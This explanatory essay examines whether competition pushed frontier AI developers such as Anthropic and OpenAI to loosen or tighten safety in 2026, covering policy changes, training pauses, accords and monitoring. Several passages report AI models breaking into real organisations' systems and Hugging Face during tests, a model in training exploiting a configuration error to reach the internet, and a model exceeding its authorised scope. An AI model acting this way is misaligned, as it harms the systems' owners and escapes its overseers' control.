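Anthropic's promise to keep up with careful competitors lapses if a single frontier rival is careless. If three rivals each have an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all three can is only 51%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

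If Anthropic has no clear lead and one frontier rival is careless, neither promise to delay applies. Even then, the policy doesn't call for weaker safeguards. It lists measures the company expects to take whatever its rivals do, such as filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

For AI that can automate AI research, the measures Anthropic plans to take itself are less demanding than those it recommends for the whole industry. It thinks every developer of such a system should be able to make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies.

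Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026 specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. But Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

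This is direct evidence that competition can lead a developer to loosen a safety commitment. But Anthropic was responding to what its rivals might do, as firms do in Polborn's model, and didn't point to a rival that had just lowered its standards.

### Pauses and releases in the second half of 2026

The main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came after Anthropic loosened its policy. The table lists these pauses alongside models that competitors released or announced at about the same time.

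| Company and period | What it held back | What prompted this | Competitors' models | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 | The training pause had lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training to prepare models for release, and its largest planned run of this kind | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber capabilities | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 | Over; the large run restarted on 28 August |
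| OpenAI, late September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | Over after 11 days |
| OpenAI, from late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Four Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Still held back on 18 November |
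| Anthropic, from November | Initial training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei | Gemini 4 Neon | Training delayed until at least January |

Each of these companies held something back for days or months while competitors went ahead. If they had simply kept pace, they would have restarted work or rushed out a product when a competitor released one.

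The comparison is weak because a release doesn't show how careful a company was. Google may have tested its Gemini 4 models thoroughly. Its releases put commercial pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, so they help to test whether a company becomes less careful under pressure, but they are much less useful for testing whether a company copies a careless rival.

### Why OpenAI stopped its training

OpenAI's own incidents best explain its pauses. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

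A company that learns this about its own models has reason to be more careful whatever its rivals do, at least if each firm runs its own risk of accidents. Under a shared threshold, the news would matter mainly to the firm that had gone furthest. Much of what OpenAI did addressed its own accidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

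OpenAI told Axios that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the break-in and that it was tightening its standards as models became more capable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of preparing for the same kind of development outside OpenAI. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold, even though it may have expected rivals to build similar models soon.

OpenAI's September halt is even harder to explain as a response to rivals. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month.

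OpenAI later said its pause had hurt its competitive position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This suggests that OpenAI was not matching a rival's standards, since it would have needed to know what they were. However, OpenAI was arguing for common standards when it said this, so it had an interest in presenting itself as the firm that had lost ground by being careful.

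Competition may still have shortened the pauses. Suppose OpenAI took 11 days to check its systems but would have taken 30 if it had no rivals. Outsiders would see a company pausing on its own, even though competition had cut the pause by almost two-thirds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it would have paused without rivals.

Some of the extra caution outlasted the pauses. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trained frontier models without live internet access and reviewed their safety before each new stage of development or release. It acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases. It also monitored every internal use in which a frontier model could operate tools. IT之家 reported that staff could now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

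OpenAI may have loosened other precautions in the same months. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI weakened one part of its safety organisation shortly before it strengthened others.

Ordinary commercial caution could explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want a model that goes beyond what they have authorised, so releasing it could have lost OpenAI customers even if there was no risk of catastrophe. OpenAI held the model back for at least seven weeks, during which Google released four Gemini 4 models. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, appears in Gray Swan's tracker, so OpenAI seems to have kept developing the line.

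OpenAI's plans to sell shares could have pushed it toward either more or less caution. A company about to go public wants to show fast growth, but another break-in could scare investors away. On the weekend of Amodei's September essay, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as the end of hopes for a blockbuster share offering. Because the decision delayed a large source of money, it is stronger evidence of caution than a statement alone.

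### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test than OpenAI's pauses because no new incident forced it. The policy's rules about competitors don't seem to have required it either, and Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety."

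Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, given how close American developers are to one another. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead. He also put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size.

The delay will probably set development back by less than its full length. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the delay. However, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Reversing those transfers would be harder than changing a scheduled date.

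Amodei announced the delay 12 days after Google released Gemini 4 Neon. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents, which matter a great deal to Anthropic. Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Both decisions go against the prediction that a cautious firm loosens when a rival pulls ahead.

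A delay can have less flattering explanations. The project may be running late, which outsiders can't distinguish from a delay chosen for safety. The company may also want new laws. Amodei's essay set out principles for legislation, and *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic was preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. A company asking for legal limits on the pace of development is more convincing if it has already slowed down. David Sacks had made this point in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their appeals were probably a bid for regulatory capture.

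Anthropic's share sale may better explain the timing of its announcement than its decision to delay. The company raised about $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. Before the listing, it had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news could have caused part of that rise, but investors didn't punish Anthropic for waiting.

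Anthropic's rule on using new models to build their successors is the clearest sign that rivals still limit what it does. Freedom Bunker reports that, except for safety work, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models if it advances the frontier. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

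Fear of losing ground is the natural explanation for that difference, though Anthropic may also be testing a short wait before it adopts a longer one. If fear is the reason, Anthropic partly matches its rivals. It takes some precautions that they may not, and says it would take much stronger ones if they had to take them too.

Competition with China gives Anthropic a reason to hurry, so it can't explain why Anthropic slowed down, but it may help explain why the delay is short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, since projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. On this view, how much American developers can slow down depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, and this would be true even if the Chinese developers were as careful as Anthropic.

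### Whether caution spread from one firm to another

Employees of several companies had called for coordination before the executives did. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. According to the statement, each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

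John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This could matter if firms are in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the others. A public list of employees who want the option to slow down gives each firm some reason to expect restraint from its rivals. The list doesn't bind the companies, whose employees commented in a personal capacity.

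Berkowitz reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, within nine hours of its publication. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown and his company had received an F in that summer's AI Safety Index.

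Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, but said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay suggests that a company can hold back its own product without wanting to coordinate with others.

Amodei says caution can spread between companies through hiring. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good, but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much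 it matters to recruits.

His more serious objection is to the strategy as a whole. By competing at the frontier, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build more powerful systems faster, and he considers even the best current safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei also gives no figures and names no rivals in his account.

Rivals can also make each other more careful by revealing a danger. Axios reports that Anthropic found evidence of its own models' break-ins after OpenAI disclosed what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure may have shown Anthropic what to look for. If so, Anthropic would have become more careful because of what it learned about its own models, even if it didn't care how its safety record compared with OpenAI's.

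Much of the apparent matching among developers in September may have had common causes. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points to the Hugging Face break-in, clearer evidence that people were trying to misuse AI for biological weapons, and growing public concern. An Anthropic researcher had just left, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The midterm elections were 51 days away, some members of Congress wanted to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a forced pause. Every large developer faced these pressures at once, so they might all have promised restraint even without reacting to one another.

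Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. That would explain the statements well, since they took little effort and might prevent a law. It explains OpenAI's 11-day halt less convincingly, because the halt immediately followed an incident and stopped work that the company valued.

Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by continuing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. This fits their request for common rules but fits their conduct less well, because each stopped some work without a guarantee that the other would. A company may accept a short pause when it wouldn't accept a long one, especially if it fears its own next accident.

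### Which promises had taken effect by December

Anthropic had made some progress on outside scrutiny by letting METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated, according to WPXI, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. The estimate appeared only weeks before the November essay, so Anthropic had not visibly slowed down when it announced the delay.

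It is less clear how far OpenAI had kept its matching promise. In August, before Altman made the promise, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. But investigating one incident is a much smaller task than checking a company's everyday practices from the inside.

The promise to slow down included no agreed measure of pace, so the companies could keep releasing new models without clearly breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models after September and said they meant to moderate the pace of development, not stop it. Google released its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had called the direction of Amodei's essay correct.

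The most formal commitment came on 29 September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In his model, the audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains just as much from speeding up.

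The accord itself would not penalize a firm that signed and ignored it, but the audits could still embarrass the firm or give its customers a reason to leave. They might also let the more cautious signatories see what their rivals are doing, which would make it easier for them to restrain themselves as long as the others did too.

OpenAI proposed a stronger arrangement on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. According to OpenAI, developers could then keep improving their models without the more careful firms falling behind.

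The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It also depends on measuring how capable each firm's models are. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published results for its own models, but it calculated them on its internal code, so rivals can't check them.
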